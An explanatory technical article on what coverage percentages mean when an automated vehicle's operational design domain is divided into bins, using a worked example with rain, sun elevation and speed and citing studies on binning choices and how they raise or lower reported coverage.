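# What a coverage percentage means when operating conditions are divided into bins

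## What a coverage percentage counts

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which developers designed a system to operate. Engineers use the term mostly for automated vehicles, for which the standard SAE J3016 defines it to include limits on weather, geography and time of day, and traffic and road features that must be present or absent. Aviation engineers have since adopted the term for learned functions on aircraft.

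ASAM, a standards association of carmakers and their suppliers, gives two example ODDs in its concept paper for OpenODD, a language for writing ODDs that software can read. A slow passenger pod might have an ODD of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists on them. A motorway system might have an ODD limited to four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions. ASAM uses a separate term, operational domain, for the conditions the vehicle will actually meet, and expects it to differ from the ODD in most cases. If it starts to rain on the motorway, for example, the second vehicle is outside its ODD.

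Developers set such limits because they can't show that the vehicle is safe everywhere. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins gives two typical reasons. Cameras may work poorly when bright sunlight strikes them at an oblique angle, and water or ice on the road changes the stopping distance. Once the limits are set, the developers must argue that the vehicle operates safely within them. Coverage describes how much of the range within those limits the tests have reached.

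Statistical evidence of safety from road driving would take billions of kilometres, according to *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025). Developers therefore test selected situations, and they need a way to judge when they have selected enough. Alexander and colleagues, cited in the same review, say that any measure for this purpose should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven doesn't meet these requirements because it has no upper limit. The number of failures found doesn't meet them either, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

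A coverage percentage needs a denominator. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) acknowledges that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. Developers can instead list operating conditions and divide each into a manageable number of bins. Every coverage figure of the kind discussed here uses such a list in place of the full set of driving situations.

### Attributes, bins and cells

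An attribute is one condition listed in the ODD, such as rain intensity or speed. The ISO (2023) specification of ODDs for road vehicles includes both static and dynamic attributes.

A bin is one of the intervals or categories into which an attribute is divided. Some attributes, such as road type, already come in categories, but a continuous one like speed has to be divided into intervals. In Foretellix's test software, an engineer who enters a speed range of 10 to 130 km/h and a step of 10 gets 12 bins. Each bin includes its lower edge and excludes its upper edge, so a run at exactly 20 km/h counts in the second bin.

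A cell is a combination of one bin from each attribute. Some aviation documents call it a hypercube. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats each cell as a distinct operating condition. The number of cells is the product of the bin counts, so three attributes with *a*, *b* and *c* bins give *a* × *b* × *c* cells.

Full-combination coverage is then a fraction:

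coverage = required cells that hold at least the required number of tests ÷ all required cells

For a data set, data points are counted instead of tests. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses this fraction for learned functions in aviation. It sets the required number at one data point per cell and accepts only 100% coverage as sufficient.

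A small invented case will serve from here on. Suppose a team is testing a car that drives itself by day, and lists three attributes:

| Attribute | Assumed limits | Bins | Width of each bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain intensity | 0 to 20 mm/h | 4 | 5 mm/h |
| Sun elevation | 0 to 60 degrees | 6 | 10 degrees |
| Speed | 0 to 120 km/h | 6 | 20 km/h |

That makes 4 × 6 × 6 = 144 cells. The limits are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from a real vehicle's ODD, but they are plausible. For example, the sun's maximum elevation in Hamburg is about 60 degrees. Bins follow the edge rule above, except that the top bin of each attribute also includes its upper limit. For now, the team requires one run in each of the 144 cells.

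The simple count also assumes that rain, sun and speed each stay within a single bin for a whole run, so that one run fills one cell. In practice, a run can cross several cells. A car that accelerates from standstill to 120 km/h under steady rain and sun passes through six cells in under a minute, and a team that counts data points, as Stefani and colleagues do, would credit it with all six. The team still has to judge whether a few seconds in a cell are enough to test it.

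### Six runs and two percentages

The team now makes six runs.

| Run | Rain (mm/h) | Sun elevation (degrees) | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 15 | 30 |
| 3 | 12 | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 17 | 35 | 70 |
| 5 | 3 | 45 | 90 |
| 6 | 8 | 55 | 110 |

Every bin of each attribute appears in its column: 4 of 4 for rain, 6 of 6 for sun and 6 of 6 for speed. Counted one attribute at a time, the team's coverage is 100%. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for judging whether a set of simulated driving tests is adequate, also computes the coverage of a single attribute by dividing the bins reached by the admissible bins. It then adds a count over pairs of attributes, on the grounds that failures often arise when a context and a behaviour act together.

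Go along the rows instead, and the six runs fill six cells. Full-combination coverage is 6 ÷ 144, or 4.2%.

Some of the 138 empty cells would worry an engineer. The only run with the sun below 10 degrees was at 10 km/h. The heaviest rain occurred only at 70 km/h with the sun fairly high. No run combined a low sun with motorway speed, although Hawkins's two reasons for having limits, glare in the camera and a long stopping distance, would both apply in those conditions.

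*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) gives a smaller example with the same structure. It has three attributes with three bins each, which makes 27 cells, and six data points. Several points share a cell, so the six fill only three cells. Those three cells include every bin of every attribute, but full-combination coverage is 3 ÷ 27, or about 11%.

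The two percentages constrain each other loosely. A cell can be filled only if some run has reached each of its bins, so full-combination coverage can never exceed the product of the single-attribute figures. Suppose a different set of runs reached 3 of the 4 rain bins, 5 of the 6 sun bins and all 6 speed bins. It could have filled at most 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 of the 144 cells, or 62.5%, and must have filled at least six, one for each speed bin. A low single-attribute figure is therefore informative because it limits full-combination coverage. A figure of 100% on every attribute provides almost no information about combinations. In the running example, full-combination coverage could still be anywhere from 4.2% to 100%.

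Gaps of this size also occur in published work. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) report in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* that simulated aircraft encounters reached between 64% and 100% of each attribute's bins. In another paper, which studied full combinations, the same group found that 3.36% of cells were filled. The figures are not directly comparable because the two papers use different ranges and bins.

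Coverage also depends on how many tests each cell requires. If the team had required two runs in every cell, its six runs would give zero coverage, because no cell has two. Cheng and colleagues instead count each data point up to its cell's quota, so the same runs would count as 6 of 288, or 2.1%. The two rules give the same result when the quota is one, as it is in the examples that follow.

### What a filled cell proves

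If the team continues until all 144 cells hold a run, it will have tested the car at least once in every listed combination of conditions. Full coverage doesn't show that the car passed those tests, because a run fills its cell even if the car hits a parked van. The team could reach 100% coverage with a failure in every cell.

Stefani and colleagues, in their study of full combinations, call coverage an exercising criterion, meaning that a data point in a cell shows only that someone exercised the system there, not whether it behaved correctly. To verify behaviour in a cell, a team needs a pass criterion and enough evidence that the system meets it throughout the cell. They regard coverage as necessary but not sufficient for a safety argument.

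They support the distinction with a model from software testing by Voas. For a test to expose a fault, it has to execute the faulty part of the program, the execution has to corrupt the program's internal state, and the corruption has to reach an observable output. Filling a cell ensures only the execution. For example, suppose a car drives into a low sun at 110 km/h and glare blinds the camera for two seconds, but nothing happens because the lane ahead is empty. The run passes and the cell is filled, even though the fault remains.

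A pass is also weak evidence about the rest of its own cell. In the top speed bin, 100 to 120 km/h, a car braking at a constant 5 m/s² needs about 77 metres to stop from 100 km/h and about 111 metres from 120 km/h. If the car stops 10 metres short of an obstacle in a run at 100 km/h, the cell counts as covered, but at 120 km/h the car would hit the same obstacle if it began braking at the same moment. Rain, sun elevation and any conditions that nobody listed also vary within the cell. To extend one pass to the whole cell, a team has to argue, on grounds other than the coverage count, that the system behaves alike across it.

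The gap between coverage and performance is even wider for data sets. Hawkins notes that developers also use the ODD to assess the coverage of their training and validation data. A cell full of training images shows that developers collected images under those conditions, but the model's performance on them has to be measured separately.

An empty cell supports a firmer conclusion than a full one, because it means that no test took place in that combination. The analysis by Stefani and colleagues prints a list of the missing combinations, which engineers then turn into new scenarios and run. That list is arguably more useful than the percentage. In the running example, the team can plan a test from "no run above 20 km/h with the sun below 10 degrees" but not from "4.2%".

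### What the bare figure leaves open

A reader given a coverage percentage without the calculation behind it needs to know which attributes the developers listed, how they divided them into bins, and which combinations they required.

The choice of attributes comes first because the number of cells depends on it. If the team had not thought of the sun, it would have had 4 × 6 = 24 cells of rain and speed, and the same six runs would have filled 25% of them. Its coverage figure would have been six times as high, although the team would have learned nothing new about its car. Hawkins warns that conditions missing from the ODD may escape the whole assurance process and appear later as unanticipated hazards.

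People have to choose the bins, just as they have to choose the list. ASAM treats some partition of the ODD as a precondition for measuring coverage, and its own example shows how much discretion that involves. Lanes under 2.0 metres might count as narrow, those from 2.0 to 3.0 metres as regular and the rest as wide, but on a highway the cutoff for "narrow" might be 2.3 metres. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* notes that ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, requires well-defined coverage but leaves the boundaries to standards for the particular field or, where none exist, to expert judgement. Two careful teams could therefore divide the same ODD differently without either making a mistake.

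ASAM says in its concept paper that the question of what a set of scenarios covers is ambiguous. It could mean which attributes the scenarios address, which values of each attribute, or which combinations of values. All three readings are in use. De Gelder and colleagues describe a published metric that measures each continuous parameter separately and does not count combinations. ASAM's *Coverage*, part of its standard for describing driving scenarios, provides for "cross coverage", which displays every combination of the chosen items. T-way coverage falls between these two and counts the combinations of values for every set of *t* attributes.

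A team that counts full combinations must still decide which cells belong in the denominator. It may have good reasons to exclude some, for instance because their conditions can't physically occur together, but the percentage doesn't show whether the exclusions are justified. If the team in the running example required only the six cells it had already tested, it would report 100%.

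## Dividing a continuous condition into bins

Before a team can say which cells it requires, it has to choose what to measure for each continuous attribute, over what range, and where to put the edges between bins. The equal steps in the running example aren't based on anything known about the car, and a reader of any coverage figure should ask whether its bins have a better basis.

### Measuring the right quantity

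Rain intensity in millimetres per hour is an obvious attribute to use because weather services already record it, but it affects sensors only indirectly. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, loses range in rain because drops absorb or scatter some of the light. The effect of a drop depends strongly on its size relative to the wavelength of the light, so the same amount of water weakens the signal differently depending on whether it falls as many small drops or a few large ones. For this reason, the UK's national measurement institute (NPL) and weather service (the Met Office) conclude in their *Proof of concept report* on testing vehicle sensors that a test facility has to measure drop sizes as well as the rain rate.

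They give an example using lidar ranges calculated from plausible assumptions, not measured in trials. The lidar detects objects up to 110 metres away in clear conditions and 70 metres in steady artificial rain of 100 mm/h. Outdoors, in showers with the same nominal rate, its range varies between 66 and 78 metres. A team could narrow its rain bin to exactly 100 mm/h and still find a 12-metre spread in lidar range within it.

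For a camera, visibility in metres may be a better quantity than rain rate. *Water in the atmosphere*, from the UK's National Meteorological Library and Archive, notes that drizzle reduces visibility more than the same amount of water falling as rain, because it has so many small drops. The American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *rain* also says that drizzle reduces visibility much more than light rain. Rain rate also doesn't measure water that has already fallen, which can still affect sensors. In the NPL and Met Office case, a radar mounted behind the bumper loses much of its range because a film of water forms on the bumper. A car following a lorry can drive through dense spray after the rain has stopped, when the rain rate is zero.

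A measured rain rate also depends on the area and length of time the measurement covers. A rain gauge collects water over tens of square centimetres for about a minute, while a weather radar takes a nearly instantaneous reading over about a square kilometre. A car's sensor senses along a narrow beam a few tens of metres long, where the rain may be much heavier than the average. NPL and the Met Office warn that a sensor that works at 50 mm/h in a test chamber may fail in real rain that a weather radar measures at 50 mm/h. For this reason PAS 1883, a British specification of ODD attributes, suggests stating the area and period behind a rainfall value, but doesn't prescribe either.

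One remedy is to define a bin by two quantities. In an example from ASAM's concept paper, rain counts as heavy only if it exceeds 5 mm/h and its drops exceed 1 mm in diameter. Whether this helps depends on the sensor. Rain of 6 mm/h in 0.8 mm drops might hinder a camera more than rain at the same rate in 2 mm drops, but only the rain with larger drops would count as heavy.

Sun elevation has a similar weakness. Glare depends on the angle between the sun and the direction in which the camera points. For a level, forward-facing camera,

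cos θ = cos *e* × cos *a*

where θ is that angle, *e* is the sun's elevation and *a* is the horizontal angle between the car's heading and the sun. With the sun 5 degrees above the horizon, a car driving straight towards it has θ = 5 degrees. After a right-angle turn θ is 90 degrees, and on the return journey it is 175 degrees. All three situations fall in the lowest elevation bin. Run 1 in the running example filled a cell with the sun at 5 degrees, but the team didn't record whether the car was facing it.

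A 5% uphill gradient also tilts the camera upwards by almost 3 degrees, and cloud can remove the glare altogether. Stefani and colleagues suggest converting categories such as time of day into ranges of illuminance, the amount of light falling on a surface. Measured illuminance would at least vary with cloud cover.

The quantity closest to the physical cause isn't always the best attribute, because the car or its operator has to know during a journey whether conditions are still within the ODD, and nobody can measure drop sizes along every road. NPL and the Met Office therefore want test conditions to correspond to something operators can measure affordably in service. A sensible compromise is to keep rain rate as the attribute but record visibility and drop size during tests, so the team can see how much both vary within a bin.

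### Range and end bins

The range normally follows from the limits of the ODD. Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues, in *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, suggest two sources for such limits: expert knowledge, such as the manufacturer's top speed for a vehicle, and real-world data, such as observed rain intensities. (SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, is the subject of the standard ISO 21448.)

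The ends of the range need particular care. In the running example, the lowest rain bin extends from 0 to 5 mm/h, so a run on a dry road fills it. The team could fill 36 of its 144 cells without testing in rain. If the car faces different challenges on dry and wet roads, dry conditions should have their own bin.

A closed upper limit on the highest bin forces the team to decide where the ODD ends. If the bin were open, such as "over 50 mm/h", a single run at 51 mm/h would fill it, and nobody could calculate what share of the bin that run represented.

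### Setting the edges

Equal width is the simplest rule. Anyone can reproduce the edges from the range and the number of bins, and the team has little room to adjust them to suit tests it has already run. But equal steps in an attribute may not be equal steps in difficulty. For a car braking at 5 m/s², the braking distance increases by 3 metres across the lowest speed bin, 0 to 20 km/h, and by 34 metres across the highest, 100 to 120 km/h.

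The team could instead divide the braking distance into six equal parts, which would put the bin edges at about 49, 69, 85, 98 and 110 km/h. But car parks and city streets would then fall in the same bin, a poor choice for testing whether the car detects pedestrians.

Equal-frequency binning places the edges so that each bin holds the same share of recorded driving. Suppose recorded rain rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2 mm/h. Four equally filled bins then have edges at about 0.6, 1.4 and 2.8 mm/h, and the top bin, from 2.8 to 20 mm/h, takes up 86% of the range. Every bin has plenty of data for estimating its failure rate. For safety testing, however, this division is close to the opposite of what the team needs, because the bins are narrow for the light rain the car meets every week and one very wide bin covers everything heavier. The edges also move whenever the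 team adds data from another city.

Clustering is another way to derive groups from data. Stefani and colleagues describe a method by Weissensteiner that uses clustering to reduce the number of scenarios a team has to test, but they object that the method doesn't account for complex interactions between attributes.

Published weather classes have the advantage that the team didn't invent them, and weather records may show how often each class occurs. However, there are several sets of classes. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has international criteria, and national and regional services have their own, including the Norwegian weather service (Yr, *What does light and heavy rain mean*) and a Malaysian state's rainfall service (iHydro Sarawak, 2026).

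| Source | Light or slight (mm/h) | Moderate (mm/h) | Heavy (mm/h) | Above heavy (mm/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMO | below 2.5 | 2.5 to 10 | 10 to 50 | over 50 |
| National Meteorological Library and Archive, rain other than showers | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 4 | over 4 | none |
| National Meteorological Library and Archive, showers | up to 2 | 2 to 10 | 10 to 50 | over 50 |
| American Meteorological Society | up to 2.5 | 2.6 to 7.6 | over 7.6 | none |
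| Yr | from 0.1 | 0.5 to 1 | from 1 | none |
| iHydro Sarawak | 0.5 to 10 | 11 to 30 | 31 to 60 | over 60 |

Rain at 5 mm/h is light in Sarawak, moderate under the WMO criteria and heavy in Norway. In the UK it is moderate if it falls as a shower and heavy otherwise, although the Met Office's guide *Using the map and accessing the weather layers* calls any rain of 4 mm/h or more heavy. A developer who reports tests "in heavy rain" without naming the scale therefore tells the reader very little.

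The measuring period can change the class too. WMO uses three-minute measurements, whereas Yr and iHydro Sarawak give amounts for an hour. A ten-minute downpour at 30 mm/h counts as heavy under the WMO criteria, but in an otherwise dry hour it adds up to 5 mm, which counts as light in Sarawak. The Sarawak classes also leave a gap between 10 and 11 mm, so a team that adopted them would have to decide where 10.5 mm belongs.

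Meteorologists drew up these classes to describe the weather, and there is no reason to expect a camera or lidar to start failing at one of their edges. A known physical threshold, such as the freezing point of water for road temperature, makes a better edge. The right threshold may still depend on the user. The National Meteorological Library and Archive gives visibility below 1,000 metres as the official definition of fog, which suits aviation, but considers 200 metres more realistic for motorists and expects severe disruption to transport below 50 metres.

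Some thresholds depend on two attributes. A car is in danger once its braking distance exceeds the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. If we use the lidar ranges calculated by NPL and the Met Office, and assume braking at 5 m/s² with no reaction time, this happens above about 119 km/h in clear conditions and above about 95 km/h in rain of 100 mm/h. The best edge between speed bins therefore depends on the rain, but a regular grid uses the same speed edges in every rain bin. Birkemeyer and colleagues raise a similar objection about road shape, because the speed that best represents a class may differ between a straight road and a sharp bend.

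Stefani and colleagues propose that the width of the bins should depend on how critical each attribute is to safety, with finer bins for more critical attributes. Bins that are too wide can hide a dangerous region, and bins that are too narrow produce more combinations than anyone can test. The proposal is reasonable, but the team must define criticality in advance, which takes knowledge that the tests are partly meant to provide. Engineers know that braking distance is more sensitive to speed at 110 km/h than at 10 km/h, but they may not know whether a camera is more sensitive to a small change in sun elevation at 8 degrees or at 20. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace calls for dividing the ODD at a "required granularity" but doesn't specify one.

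A team can get some of this knowledge by starting with wide bins and splitting them wherever neighbouring tests have different outcomes. If the car stops in time at 100 km/h but hits the obstacle at 120 km/h, the team tests it at 110 km/h, and then at 105 or 115 km/h depending on the result. Three such tests locate the change from pass to fail within an interval of 2.5 km/h.

Refinement concentrates testing where behaviour changes, but the new edges fit only the software version the team tested, and a retrained network may fail somewhere else. A small region of failures between two passing tests also never triggers a split, so refinement misses it. Stefani and colleagues recommend refinement for a more limited purpose. After merging attributes such as precipitation type and intensity, a team can temporarily divide the merged ranges more finely to check that no further safety-critical behaviour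 appears.

### The assumption behind every bin

However a team sets the bin edges, a pass at one point is evidence about the whole bin only if the system behaves the same way throughout the bin. Software testers use the term "equivalence class" for a set of inputs that they assume the system handles the same way.

The assumption has a formal version. Let *f*(*x*) be some measured performance of the system when the attribute has the value *x*, for example the distance left between the car and an obstacle after it has stopped. Suppose that performance changes by at most *L* for each unit of the attribute, so that for any two values *x* and *y* in the bin

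|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *y*|

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition and *L* a Lipschitz constant. Two points in a bin of width *w* are at most *w* apart, so performance varies by at most *L* × *w* across the bin. If several attributes vary at once, the bound for a cell is the sum of these products, which for three attributes is *L*₁*w*₁ + *L*₂*w*₂ + *L*₃*w*₃.

For the braking car, *L* comes from the formula for braking distance. In the bin from 100 to 120 km/h, it is about 1.85 metres per km/h, the rate at which braking distance increases with speed at 120 km/h. Multiplying this by the bin's width of 20 km/h gives a bound of 37 metres, slightly above the true variation of 34 metres. A run at 110 km/h is within 10 km/h of every speed in the bin, so if the car stops more than 18.5 metres short of the obstacle, it would also have stopped in time at 120 km/h, provided nothing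 else changed. If it stops only 5 metres short, the team can extend the result by 2.7 km/h in either direction.

A calculation like this would justify a bin width, but a useful value of *L* is rarely available for a learned system. No formula relates sun elevation to whether a neural network detects a pedestrian. Engineers can bound how much a network's output changes when its input pixels change, but for large networks, the bounds that are practical to compute are usually far larger than the actual changes. Engineers would also need to know how much each degree of sun elevation changes the pixels.

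Testing can't supply a safe value of *L* either. If the steepest change between any two runs is 2 metres per degree, then *L* is at least 2, but there may be a steeper change somewhere between the runs. In some cases no finite *L* exists. Suppose the car brakes for an object only when the network's confidence reaches 0.5. A tiny change in the light could lower the confidence from 0.51 to 0.49, and the car would go from stopping several metres short to not braking at all.

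### Searching inside a cell

Without a bound on the variation, a team can still run several tests in a cell and calculate how likely they are to reveal a hazard of a given size. Suppose, for this calculation only, that the team records the horizontal angle between the car's heading and the sun and divides it into 45-degree bins. Combined with a 10-degree bin of sun elevation, this makes a cell 10 degrees high and 45 degrees wide. Suppose that glare blinds the camera and the test fails whenever the sun is in a patch of that cell 5 degrees high and 10 degrees wide, regardless of rain or speed.

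The patch fills 50 of the 450 square degrees in the cell, or 11%. One test at a random point therefore misses it 89% of the time, and the cell counts as covered with a pass. If the hazard fills a share *s* of the cell, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss it is

(1 − *s*)^*n*

With *s* = 0.11, this falls below 10% at *n* = 20, so the team needs about 20 tests for a 90% chance of at least one hit. A 99% chance takes 40 tests. A patch half as high and half as wide fills 2.8% of the cell, and the team needs 82 tests for a 90% chance of hitting it. Running 20 tests in each of the 144 cells of the running example would take 2,880 runs.

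The formula assumes that every point in the cell is equally likely to be chosen and that the system fails whenever the sun is in the patch. If the system failed only half the time there, the team would need 41 tests instead of 20. The team also has to assume a size for the hazard, because it doesn't know *s* before finding the hazard.

Evenly spaced tests can do better than random ones. If the team divides the cell into two rows and five columns and tests the centre of each part, the ten tests are certain to hit any patch of 5 by 10 degrees aligned with the grid. A narrower or slanting patch could still fall between them. Spacing the tests this way is the same as using ten smaller cells with one test in each, so a team with a limited number of tests can use either more bins or more tests per bin.

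Repeating one representative test is the least informative way to look for a hazardous patch within a cell. If the team always tests the midpoint and the hazard lies in a corner, they will miss it on every run.

### Fixed or random values

Birkemeyer and colleagues compared fixed and random values in a simulation study of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the vehicle ahead. They described driving scenarios with 31 continuous parameters and had experts divide each into three ranges. To measure how good a set of tests was, they created 50 versions of the controller with randomly inserted faults and counted how many of those versions the tests detected.

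They chose the parameter values in three ways. They generated one group of test sets in which every option appeared at least once, and another in which every pair of options appeared together at least once.

| Choice of values | Scenarios in which every option appears | Scenarios in which every pair appears |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed expert value for each range | 7 | 80 |
| Random value within each range | 7 | 80 |
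| Random value from the full span of the parameter | 5 | 30 |

The researchers repeated each random selection ten times. In the sets that covered every pair, random values within the ranges found more faults than fixed values. The effect was large, and a difference at least this large would have a probability below 0.005 if the two methods were equally good. Both methods used 80 scenarios and covered every pair of the same ranges, so their coverage was identical even though one found more faults. This is probably because a fixed value tests the same point each time its range appears, while random values test many different points.

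Random values from the full span did about as well in 30 scenarios as the fixed values did in 80. In the smaller sets, they outperformed the fixed values (p = 0.042), while the advantage of random values within each range was just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. In the larger sets, random values within each range also beat those from the full span, so narrow ranges may still be useful. The results suggest that a team should vary the values inside its bins.

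Birkemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed values didn't produce equivalent behaviour in all scenarios, even though experts had defined the ranges. They tested a single driving function and used artificial faults, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to a camera-based system.

Random values can also produce a run that is of little use for testing cruise control because no other vehicle comes near the car. The researchers therefore redrew the values, up to 50 times, until an object appeared in the sensor's field of view within the first ten seconds. This clearly helped only in the small sets with values from the full span (p = 0.03). The median extra simulation effort was 1.2% for values from the full span and 14% for values within the narrower ranges, where suitable values may be rare.

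## How the choice of bins changes the percentage

A team can change its coverage percentage after testing ends by redrawing the bins. For randomly chosen tests, a short formula gives the size of the change.

### Expected coverage from random tests

Suppose a team makes *n* independent runs under randomly chosen conditions and requires *m* cells. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a single run lands in cell *i*. The run misses that cell with probability 1 − *p*ᵢ, so all *n* runs miss it with probability (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*. The average of this probability over the *m* cells is the expected share of empty cells, and expected coverage is the remainder:

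expected coverage = 1 − (1/*m*) × Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*n*

If a run is equally likely to land in any cell, each *p*ᵢ equals 1/*m* and the formula becomes

expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/*m*)^*n*

Engineers who verify computer chips use the same formula. In *NOVA*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tune a random test generator to fill bins that earlier tests missed. They maximise the expected number of filled bins in a group of related bins, because a single bin is either filled or empty and so can't show whether the tuning is getting closer to filling it.

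Suppose the team in the running example makes 500 runs, choosing rain, sun elevation and speed uniformly at random within their limits. The team can divide the three ranges coarsely, as before, or finely.

| Bins (rain × sun × speed) | Cells | Average runs per cell | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 × 2 | 8 | 62.5 | practically 100% |
| 4 × 6 × 6 | 144 | 3.5 | 96.9% |
| 20 × 30 × 24 | 14,400 | 0.035 | 3.4% |

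All three rows use the same 500 runs, so what the team has learned about the car doesn't change. With 144 cells, the team should expect four or five to stay empty. With 14,400 cells, it should expect to fill about 491, because few runs share a cell. Even perfectly spaced runs could fill only 500 cells, or 3.5%.

When there are more than a few dozen cells, expected coverage is close to 1 − e^(−*n*/*m*), which depends only on the average number of runs per cell. An average of one run per cell gives about 63%, two gives 86% and three gives 95%. A team can therefore come close to choosing its coverage by changing the number of bins. If it divides rain into three bins instead of four, the number of cells falls to 108 and expected coverage rises from 96.9% to 99.0%.

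Unequal probabilities always lower expected coverage, because more runs repeat common cells that are already filled while rare cells stay empty. Suppose the team takes its 500 runs from ordinary driving, where 90% of runs are spread evenly among the 36 cells with the lightest rain and 10% among the other 108. The common cells are almost certain to fill, but each rare cell has a 63% chance of staying empty. Expected coverage of the 144 cells is then 53%, compared with 97% if every cell were equally likely.

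The formula also assumes that tests are independent, which recorded data rarely are. In a study of full combinations, Stefani and colleagues had 1.97 million rows of simulated flight data and 192,000 cells, or about ten rows per cell. If the rows had been independent and evenly spread, they would have filled more than 99.99% of the cells. Even if nine rows in ten had fallen outside the required ranges, the rest would have filled about 64%. The rows actually filled 3.36%. Successive rows often came from the same simulated encounter, a moment apart, and nobody had designed the encounters to fill the grid. The formula is therefore useful as a benchmark, because a measured percentage far below it shows that the tests cluster or that some cells are hard to reach.

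### Moving the edges

Coverage can change even if the number of bins stays the same. Suppose the team tests the car at 18, 22, 58, 62, 98 and 102 km/h. With edges at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 km/h, each run falls in a different bin and the team has covered 6 of 6 speed bins. If the team moves these edges up by 5 km/h, the runs fall in pairs into three bins and coverage drops to 50%.

This can happen by accident, because engineers like to test at round numbers and often put bin edges there too. Suppose the team plans runs at 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120 km/h. Under the rule that a bin includes its lower edge, no run falls in the lowest bin, while the runs at 100 and 120 km/h both fall in the highest. Coverage is 5 of 6 bins, or 83%. If the car records each speed 0.1 km/h too low, the runs fall in six different bins and coverage is 100%.

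Random tests are much less sensitive to where the bin edges fall. For the 500 random runs, moving the speed edges up by 5 km/h lowers expected coverage of the 144 cells only from 96.9% to 96.5%. If a small shift changes a result substantially, many of the tests probably lie close to the edges.

### Choices that raise the figure

An open-ended top bin can count as covered even when most of its range is untested. Suppose the team raises the upper rain limit of its ODD from 20 to 50 mm/h but keeps four bins, the last of which is now "15 mm/h and over". Runs at 2, 7, 12 and 16 mm/h then give 100% coverage. If the team instead used 5 mm/h bins all the way to 50 mm/h, it would have ten bins, and the same runs would cover 40% of them.

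Cutting the range short has a similar effect. A team that has never driven above 100 km/h covers at most 5 of its 6 speed bins, but if its analysis stops at 100 km/h, it can report 5 of 5. This is easy to do by accident, because many plotting tools set the range from the smallest and largest values in the data, so the bins at both ends always contain at least one value.

Stefani and colleagues guard against this in their paper on single attributes by reporting "range utilization", which is the range of the data divided by the range in the ODD. For the aircraft's own climb and descent rate, range utilization was 87.80% and bin coverage was 64.35%. If they had taken the range from the data instead of the ODD, the same filled bins would have given a bin coverage of about 73%. Range utilization is a weak measure by itself, since two extreme data points can bring it to 100%. It can also exceed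 100%. For the time remaining until the two aircraft are closest, it was 374.85% because much of the data lay outside the ODD.

Averaging the coverage of single attributes also raises the figure. In the earlier case where full-combination coverage couldn't exceed 62.5%, the three single-attribute figures average 86%. The team can raise the average to 92% by adding two attributes that are easy to cover completely, such as the day of the week and whether the radio is on. Adding the same attributes to a full-combination count would multiply the number of cells by 14.

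Giving an attribute only one bin is the same as leaving it out. The collision-avoidance system that Stefani and colleagues studied has five input variables, which make 55,296,000 cells at the bin widths they chose. They reduced this to 192,000 by giving one bin each to the other aircraft's climb rate, which didn't vary in their simulations, and the system's previous advice, which has nine possible values. They filled 6,455 of these cells. With all the bins kept, the same simulations could have filled at most 58,095 cells, or about 0.1% of the 55,296,000. They explain that the previous advice keeps the system from switching back and forth and doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft. This is a sensible reason to leave it out, but using single bins for these two variables made their coverage at least 32 times as high.

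Requiring only one test per cell is the most lenient rule. With the 500 random runs and 144 cells, the expected share of cells that meet the requirement is 97% for at least one run, 86% for at least two, 27% for at least five and 0.3% for at least ten. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work on single attributes, where one data point fills a bin. They suggest that future work should calculate statistically how many samples each bin needs.

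Raising the requirement doesn't help, however, if the team counts video frames instead of runs. If the earlier acceleration from standstill to 120 km/h takes 20 seconds at a steady rate, a camera running at 30 frames per second records 100 frames in each of the six speed bins. Repeating the acceleration once for every combination of a rain bin and a sun bin takes 24 runs, or eight minutes of driving. The team can then report 100% full-combination coverage with 100 data points in every cell, even though the car has met each combination of rain and sun only once and has never driven at a steady speed.

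The same effect appears in the flight data. Stefani and colleagues report 100% bin coverage for the time remaining until closest approach, with the data spread almost evenly across all 100 bins. They attribute this to recording at a fixed rate while the remaining time counts down steadily in every encounter. Their simulated encounters began about 55 seconds before closest approach and the ODD covers the last 40 seconds, so a single encounter, recorded often enough, could fill every bin. The 100% is therefore almost no evidence that the encounters were varied.

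A simple correction is to count each run at most once per cell. One acceleration would still count toward six cells, but it could no longer meet a five-run requirement in any of them on its own. A team could also require a minimum time in each cell.

### Choices that lower the figure

Bins can also be too fine. If the team divided sun elevation into half-degree bins and left rain and speed unchanged, it would have 2,880 cells, and the expected coverage of its 500 random runs would fall from 97% to 16%. It would then count a cell as untested even if it had tested the same rain and speed with the sun half a degree lower, which is about the width of the sun's disc. It's hard to see why a camera would need a separate test for each half-degree.

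Measurement accuracy also limits how narrow the bins can usefully be. If a rain machine can hold its rate only to within 2 mm/h, a team using bins of 1 mm/h can't tell which bin a run belongs to. Low coverage would then partly reflect how the runs happened to be labelled.

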